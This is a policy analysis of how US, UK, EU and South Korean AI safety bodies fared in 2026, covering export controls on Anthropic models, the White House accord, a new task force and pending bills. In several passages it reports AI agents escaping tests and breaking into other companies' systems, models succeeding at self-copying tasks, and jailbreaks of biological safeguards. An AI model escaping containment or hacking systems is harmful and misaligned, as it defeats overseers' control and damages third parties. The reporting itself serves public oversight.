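The Commerce Department formally made the decision in June to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a newer version of the model that had alarmed governments in April, but several people with access to the president competed to influence it. Transformer lists Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less influential than the others even though his own department issued the order.

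Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos. They included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Politico also described him as leading talks with Anthropic's executives on restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. But Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to reopen access, while a deputy at the National Economic Council pushed for terms more favourable to the industry.

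CAISI's tests might have supplied the evidence of danger that led to the restriction, or they might have checked the safeguards well enough for officials to lift it. Kessler's testimony to Congress implied the first. The reporting, like Anthropic's own account, supports the second better, since it places Fall in the negotiations after the restriction. A tester brought in after a restriction to help end it has some influence, but much less than one whose findings the government waits for before deciding.

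Less is known about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration delayed its release and then approved it, and Transformer says that CAISI was again only peripherally involved. As evidence, it notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents list several weaknesses that UK AISI found in their models and none that CAISI found. This comparison could be unfair to CAISI, because officials had told it to keep its assessments to itself, and its testers may have found weaknesses that the companies fixed without naming them.

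The president's order was supposed to replace this kind of improvisation with a procedure. But officials restricted Anthropic's models ten days after he signed it, before the classified test existed. They used export law, which gave the Commerce Department a power that the order had disclaimed.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems breaking into other people's computers, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports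 that the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official documents wherever the law allowed. By the next day, NIST had retitled its long-standing web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became CAISSI shortly afterwards. Unlike the 2025 name change, this one probably reflects a government-wide rule on vocabulary rather than a decision about the centre.

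Five days later, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles and has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

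The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Its report to the president is due to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The Force instead warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification, and asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to build a system for reporting incidents.

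The Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. CAISI already works on most of these. Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council, which appears to be the same body. A council can take a wider view than a laboratory and may well ask CAISI for evidence, but it will decide which of the centre's findings reach the president.

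On 3 December members of the Force met the companies to set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. CAISI has no part in any of the commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies choose and pay the auditors, it isn't obvious what the government's own testers are for. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn raised this question with Associated Press.

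Clayton has cited finance as a model, because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed ways of measuring risk together with the firms they supervise. Both regulators can also compel those firms to comply. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Any future president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

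### Was anyone still paying attention?

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, then barely changed, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. People can worry about AI without following it, so Pew's question about how much they have heard or read about AI is a closer measure of salience. The share who answered "a lot" rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025.

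So when Lutnick changed the centre's mission in June 2025, public concern was high but no longer rising, and more people were following the subject than before. These surveys predate Mythos. The evidence for 2026 is rougher, mostly events themselves and journalists' descriptions of the public mood. CBS News wrote in September of mounting concern about the threats, and the Associated Press wrote in November of growing public anxiety over AI agents that had escaped control. Reporters covering AI may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, but attention is very unlikely to have declined given the events of that year.

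| 2026 | What brought AI into the news | What changed at CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic released Mythos | The White House removed the director after four days |
| May | The White House prepared an order on AI security | An announcement of new testing agreements came off the website |
| June | The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials stopped it publishing assessments |
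| July | AI agents broke into real companies | The removed director's successor resigned |
| September | Six companies signed the White House accord | An order on terminology led to a new name |
| October and November | The Super Intelligence Force began work | Former officials said that staff had to report informally to the White House |

Fading attention can't explain these changes, because attention didn't fade. The timing fits the shelter prediction, that politicians take decisions back from experts when an issue becomes prominent. But the table can't prove it, because so much happened in AI during 2026 that almost any change at the centre would have coincided with a dramatic event.

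The best-known developers wanted to strengthen CAISI, whereas the erosion prediction also assumes that an industry wants to weaken its overseer. OpenAI published a proposal in June to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its representatives urged officials to preserve the centre's power. OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer a civilian laboratory that can't stop a launch over security agencies that might try, and a good result from the laboratory reassures customers. The industry's influence is easier to see in Trump's decision to drop the May draft of the executive order after Sacks objected.

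### Party, company, secrecy or law?

Partisan turnover explains much of what happened in 2025, as Lewis's statistics on American agencies would suggest. But by 2026 CAISI was largely the administration's own. Lutnick had named it, Trump's plan had set its tasks, and a former Trump official was running it when it was ordered to stop publishing, so Republicans had no obvious partisan reason to stop it.

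Hostility to Anthropic is the best explanation for the removal of Burns and may have influenced the restriction of the company's models. It explains little else, since the announcement that disappeared in May concerned Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the ban on publishing covered every company's models. The administration also delayed a release by OpenAI, whose president later signed the accord at the White House.

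National security is a more serious explanation. Publishing which model is best at finding holes in software, and which safeguards fail, could help an attacker choose a tool. The same concern could justify a classified test and an undisclosed threshold. However, security doesn't obviously require the government to hide the existence of testing agreements that the companies were happy to announce, or to withhold an entire voluntary framework when it could black out the sensitive parts. In 2025 CAISI published results on DeepSeek's cyber abilities and on how easily its safeguards failed, and Lutnick celebrated them. A consistent policy of secrecy would have covered those results too, though Mythos may have changed officials' minds about what is dangerous to reveal.

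Some officials saw the publication ban as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, according to Hindustan Times. The ban could reflect both that motive and a genuine concern about security, since a cyber director who believes that AI is a security threat will naturally think that security officials should run the tests. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter pushes aside other risks, such as those to privacy and consumers.

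CAISI was easy to weaken because it had no statute, though that doesn't explain why anyone wanted to weaken it. Officials removed a director, deleted an announcement, stopped publishing reports and changed the reporting line without a vote in Congress or, as far as anyone has reported, a written order that staff could challenge. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, but nothing had visibly changed by November. They could not point to a law that required the centre to publish.

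A founding statute alone might not have prevented this. The Office of Financial Research has one and still lost most of its staff and narrowed its mission. Some bills before Congress would put CAISI into statute, but to stop the June instruction, a law would have had to specifically require the centre to publish its findings.

The most likely explanation is that Mythos convinced powerful officials that model testing was important enough to control, and no law prevented them from taking control of it. This explanation is based on one centre over a few months, and much of the reporting relies on anonymous sources who may have been on the losing side.

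### Is it bad to be close to the president?

The claim that CAISI staff now answer to the White House comes from two former government officials, who told Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials knew of the conversations. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

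The change would have less legal effect than it might seem, because CAISI's head has always answered to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. CAISI never had the independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. But NIST's leaders and the Commerce Department did stand between the testers and the president's political staff. Critics fear that without this separation the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology companies. An informal arrangement is particularly hard to oversee, because it leaves no document for Congress to request.

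Others told Associated Press that the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. This argument has some merit. In June 2026 CAISI's position deep inside the Commerce Department gave it little protection, and Politico listed no one from the centre among the people in the first discussions of Mythos. An evaluator who reports to the White House has at least a chance of being heard before officials decide. In Britain, a senior figure at UK AISI also advises the prime minister, which may help explain that institute's greater influence.

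If the optimists are right, the centre should soon get a permanent director, a larger budget or a defined role in release decisions. In November it had none of these, although the arrangement was very new. Transformer had reported earlier that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards, which would be a real gain if it happened. A more prominent centre could still be less honest, because staff who depend on the White House for money and access have more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

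The centre's technical work continues under its new name. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the centre. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and took little account of whether the likely benefit outweighed the risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

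The government chose chemistry as the subject, and one of Scale's leading researchers on the benchmark worked with the centre's staff. So some research involving CAISI has still reached the public despite the instruction of June 2026. But it was Scale that published the benchmark and the results for roughly 30 models. Meta, which develops models that such a test would cover, owns about 49 percent of Scale.

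## What happened to AI safety bodies in Britain, the European Union and South Korea?

Mythos also alarmed governments outside the United States, but Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, seems to have avoided losses like CAISI's in 2026. Like CAISI, it has no founding statute, so legal protection can't explain the difference. The European Union and South Korea wrote their AI bodies into law. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, but South Korea's institute can't inspect one on its own authority.

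### What Britain's money bought

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI. When the taskforce became an institute that November, the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The budget was about £50 million in 2024–25 and £66 million in 2025–26, roughly six times CAISI's. In June 2025 a Labour government set aside £240 million for the institute in its spending plans for the following years. That would be £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four, so the total doesn't show whether the budget is still growing.

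The money has let the institute hire people who could otherwise work for the companies it tests. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. It has offered experienced researchers up to about £145,000 a year, far more than most civil servants earn but less than a leading developer would pay. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times as many staff in total as CAISI.

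Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These links help its findings reach ministers quickly, but some depend on individuals, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser. Beaumont was still interim director in 2026, so UK AISI had no permanent director, which was also one of CAISI's weaknesses.

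### Access by invitation

UK AISI, like CAISI, gets access to unreleased models only if developers agree. Several companies made general promises at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government later signed written agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had shown to the institute only after the public release. The institute could do nothing about it. Rost points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses early access, so other refusals may have gone unreported.

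Developers have acted on the institute's findings when they gave it access. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that UK AISI's testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had changed its software and enforcement in response. Anthropic said the same month that one jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards because a patch wouldn't have been enough. Both companies also credited CAISI with useful findings, so UK AISI's lead over CAISI in 2025 was smaller than the companies' 2026 safety documents suggest.

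These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern advice that was fairly easy to follow. Developers want to know about weaknesses in their safeguards and can usually fix them without cancelling a launch. No developer is known to have cancelled a release because UK AISI objected to it.

There is less evidence that ministers act on the findings. Transformer says the institute has contributed to regulatory regimes across government, but doesn't name a decision that the institute changed.

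### A new name, and a law that hasn't come

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse of AI. The government said that the institute's work ["won't change"](), but also that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

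The renaming came with a partnership in which Anthropic would help the government find uses for AI in public services, according to Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The department that runs the institute therefore also wants investment and services from a company whose models the institute tests. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the new name and Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris summit's declaration as hints that the country would follow the United States towards lighter regulation.

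Rost objects that politicians, not technical considerations, changed the institute's scope, and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. He is right about who made the decision, but it seems to have changed the institute's work less than his criticism suggests. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that models succeeded at more than 60 percent of benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, though the institute thought they were still unlikely to do so in real conditions. Neither project is ordinary crime prevention. People worried about discrimination lost the most, because they could no longer expect the institute to take up their concerns.

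The institute also survived a change of governing party when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and by autumn 2025 it had worked under three technology secretaries. This is consistent with Greasley and Hanretty's statistics on British public bodies, in which a change of party hardly affected whether a body survived.

Rost also warns that nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support. This is mostly true within Britain, because no other public body there tests unreleased models for such a wide range of dangers. Some of its work would survive, such as Inspect, the open-source software it built for running evaluations, which anyone could keep using. But the software alone doesn't provide access to unreleased models or staff cleared to handle secret information about weapons.

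Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill, reportedly in part to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. Parliament had not passed it by early 2026, and the institute still had no regulatory powers that summer. Even if the bill passes, a later parliamentary majority could repeal it more easily than Congress could repeal an American law.

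### How a concern becomes a decision in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. It is a department of the Commission, which holds the enforcement powers under the Act. The office's specialists can prepare a case against a developer, but they don't have the independence of a central bank.

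Outside scientists can start the process through a scientific panel of 60 experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. Panel members can propose a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to need stricter supervision. For example, some members might propose one if they suspected that a new model could help attackers shut down power grids across Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel to approve the alert, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.

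The AI Office can then ask the panel for more information, and has two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. The panel can't open an investigation itself. The Commission may use its powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but doesn't have to, according to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. If the office decides against any action, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it turns down a panel request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert.

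| Step | What it takes | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | None announced |
| Request for information | A Commission request; the panel can ask for one if a third of its members agree | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model | A Commission decision, for example if the company's answers are insufficient | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A Commission decision | No |
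| Fine | A breach of the Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The Commission can also begin at the second step without an alert. If the answers don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel. An alert can also lead it to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

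The panel has modest protection from outside pressure. Members can't work for an AI developer, but their terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them. A member who hopes to stay has some reason not to send alerts that the Commission would find awkward.

### What the Commission has used so far

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which was probably when the news became public. Some requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies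 that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss these incidents. Its members contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped and whether it had affected the EU, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is the clearest sign so far that the panel's expertise has affected an official act.

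Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the office had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but she admitted that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies can't report what they don't know, and she said they sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

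All the companies answered the August requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the later questions on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) on the technology blog KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies to open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

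A formal case would have to show that the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official argued that the Act starts to apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission's better argument may be that developers of the riskiest models must assess the dangers that arise during development, so a badly contained test could itself be a breach. Until a court rules on this, the office's authority is least certain over the incidents that made its work urgent.

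### Few testers and a softer law

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Their work also included research funding and industrial policy, so only some of them supervised advanced models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU can demand an evaluation, but for now it has much less experience of carrying one out than UK AISI, which has been testing models since 2023.

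Three advocacy groups raised this problem in an open letter in November 2026, also signed by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also wanted the Commission to be ready to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary.

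Most of the pressure on the EU has been to regulate AI less. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Rost cites American lobbying against regulation as one influence on how the EU has put the AI Act into practice. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Its AI Office also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own models, and those inside very large online platforms.

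So industry and its allies won delays on the rules that affect thousands of European businesses, but not on those that mainly affect a few large developers, most of them American. The erosion prediction fits the delayed rules better than the rules for large developers. The latter may come under more pressure soon because, according to Bloomberg, formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

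### South Korea's institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The institute is part of a state-funded electronics research centre. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, officials called its safety requirements for the most advanced models a world first, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

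Article 12 of South Korea's AI law allows the science minister to run a safety institute but doesn't require it. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, overstates this by describing the law as establishing the institute. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, and working with other countries. A minister could probably stop running it without asking parliament to repeal anything.

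Other articles give the science ministry the powers to investigate and fine companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommended amending Article 12 to let the institute test systems already in use, track failures and publish its findings. The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $22,000), according to KoreaTechDesk. The EU's maximum is several hundred times higher, even for a small developer. The ministry has also promised companies at least a year without fines, Cooley (2026) reports, so it won't impose any before 2027.

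The institute's best-known work is research with its foreign counterparts. In 2025 it joined institutes from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere in testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information or can be used for fraud and cyberattacks. No Korean decision is publicly known to have depended on its findings. This may be because the institute is new, or because much of its advice goes to a ministry that has little reason to publicise it.

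### The network drops "safety"

UK AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and the Korean institute all belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name refers to methods rather than particular dangers, so governments that disagree about the dangers can all accept it.

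Rost writes that the network weakened after the United States withdrew from joint testing, and that its coordinating role is increasingly nominal. That seems overstated, since nine members carried out the 2025 tests of AI agents without the Americans. But the network can't require members to share findings or act on them.

### Statute, money or closeness to power?

| Body | Legal basis | Resources | Link to power | Clearest effect so far |
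|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A ministerial decision | £66 million in 2025–26 and over 100 technical staff | Its leaders include the prime minister's AI adviser | Developers fixed weaknesses it found |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | It is part of the Commission | Developers answered its questions |
| South Korea's institute | The AI Basic Act | A small research staff | It works for the science ministry | None publicly known |

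Funding has probably mattered most so far, because it paid for the testers whose findings led developers to change their safeguards. UK AISI has no basis in law but has achieved more than South Korea's institute, which has one and has achieved little. The EU's statute has been useful, though, for getting answers from companies that had volunteered too little information. Britain has no equivalent power to use if a developer stops cooperating.

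The effect of closeness to power is harder to judge, because UK AISI has had money and good connections at the same time. CAISI's experience suggests that closeness can do harm, since the White House took more interest in the centre in 2026 and stopped its public reports. Mythos alarmed both governments, but British officials don't seem to have silenced their institute. This may be partly because little depends on UK AISI's findings. The American government was deciding whether companies could release their models, while Britain had no law for making such a decision.

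The record is too short to show which of these arrangements will last. UK AISI is three years old and has been through one change of governing party. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months, and South Korea's law had been in force for less than eleven months, with no fines during that time. None of the three bodies is known to have faced the hardest test, when its experts want to stop something that the government wants to go ahead with.

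## What would make an AI safety body's authority last, and should it be hard to undo?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a founding statute. Several bills in Congress would give CAISI one, but none had become law by early December 2026. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre with a memo, but most of CAISI's losses in 2026 could have happened even with one.

### What the bills would change

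The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The text prepared for that vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre, renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, inside NIST within 60 days. The director would test American models under voluntary agreements and could assess models from rival countries, but would have no power to make or enforce rules.

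The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's recent allocation. An authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money, which Congress would still have to approve each year. The sum is fixed, so inflation would reduce its value. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman also wanted more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. The secretary could study whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency of the department, but wouldn't have to.

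The most useful part of the bill may be its requirement that the White House include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Nobody from CAISI was on Politico's list of the officials who first discussed Mythos. But attending those meetings wouldn't have guaranteed any influence, and it is hard to see who could sue if the president's staff met without the director.

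Another clause could make the centre's findings less useful. If a developer gave the centre information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. The drafters presumably wanted to reassure companies that cooperating wouldn't hurt them. But it's unclear whether "information" includes the results of tests on a model that the company supplied. If it does, the clause would have stopped the Commerce Department from relying on CAISI's tests to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026.

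On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much larger plan, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire private auditors, and CAISI's director would license and oversee them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. That ban would last three years unless Congress extended it.

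The sponsors later split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In this version, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, would handle licensing instead of CAISI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

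Losing that job might help CAISI, because *Slaughter* left Congress more room to protect a director who only tests and reports. But the AI Security and Innovation Act gives the director neither a fixed term nor any limit on dismissal.

Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would write CAISI into law, make it easier to hire technical experts, and have NIST develop testing tools and voluntary standards. An earlier version passed a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024 but expired with that Congress.

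### Who could still undo it alone

| Arrangement | Who could close the body alone | Who could still weaken it alone |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in December 2026 | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary or the White House, by instruction |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody for five years; the statute then expires unless Congress and the president renew it | The commerce secretary, by replacing the director |
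| Future of AI Innovation Act | Nobody | The commerce secretary, through appointments and instructions |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody | The commerce secretary, by appointing a director who licenses lenient auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody could abolish the under secretary's post | The commerce secretary, by replacing the under secretary or ignoring warnings |

A statute might do little to ensure that evaluations are published. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish an evaluation. This is better than having no rule, because an official who wanted to keep an evaluation unpublished would have to pressure the director, to whom Congress had given the choice. But the secretary could replace a director who resisted, and a developer could veto the publication of anything it had given the centre.

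Nobody would have to act on the centre's findings, either. The closest thing to such a duty is in the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. It would give the testing to the NSA instead. Developers would have to give the agency access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer generally couldn't release it without carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, much as drug companies could with new drugs before 1962.

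This duty would bind companies, making the findings harder for developers to ignore, but it would not bind the government. The findings would be no harder for the White House to change, because the president can dismiss the NSA's director.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that the old Congress hasn't passed when the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte had hoped to combine the pieces of his package for a vote in December, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

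Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and much further from the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. Any bill will therefore need some Republican votes and almost certainly Trump's signature. Trahan also has a longer-term reason to keep Obernolte's support, since Patashnik expects later Congresses to repeal laws that one party passed alone.

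The elections may help CAISI even if no bill passes. Lewis's estimates imply that divided government roughly halves an agency's risk of termination. The new committee chairs can also hold hearings on why the centre stopped publishing, and can demand the unpublished assessments. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may become one of them.

The ban on state laws is the most divisive part of the package. Civil society groups and labour organisations oppose it, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Putting CAISI into statute won every vote in committee. Combining the two measures puts the CAISI measure at risk, but also gives developers, who want a single national rule, a reason to push for the whole package.

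A ban on state rules could also outlast the federal oversight meant to replace them. A secretary could appoint a passive under secretary in a day, but states couldn't step in until the ban expired or Congress passed a law to lift it. Trahan's revised version largely avoids this problem because it would let states keep stricter rules.

### Would private auditors protect oversight?

The FRONTIER Act and several state measures leave much of the checking to private firms. The FRONTIER Act would make this scrutiny compulsory. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have rewarded developers for accepting it, by letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct.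 Illinois's SB 315, one of three state safety laws that Trahan's office named as targets of the federal ban, also relies on outside audits.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's release or its use inside the company.

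Spreading authority this way would make it harder for one official to suppress a finding. The White House can tell a government laboratory to stop publishing, but large developers would have a legal duty to publish redacted reports of their annual compliance audits. State attorneys general, whom the president can't dismiss, could also choose to receive the audits and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The verifiers would have a commercial reason to defend the law, which would make them the kind of organised group that Patashnik thinks a reform needs.

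Supporters also think private verifiers would cope better with technical change. King, a research fellow at the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that competing firms would keep improving their methods. But it also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

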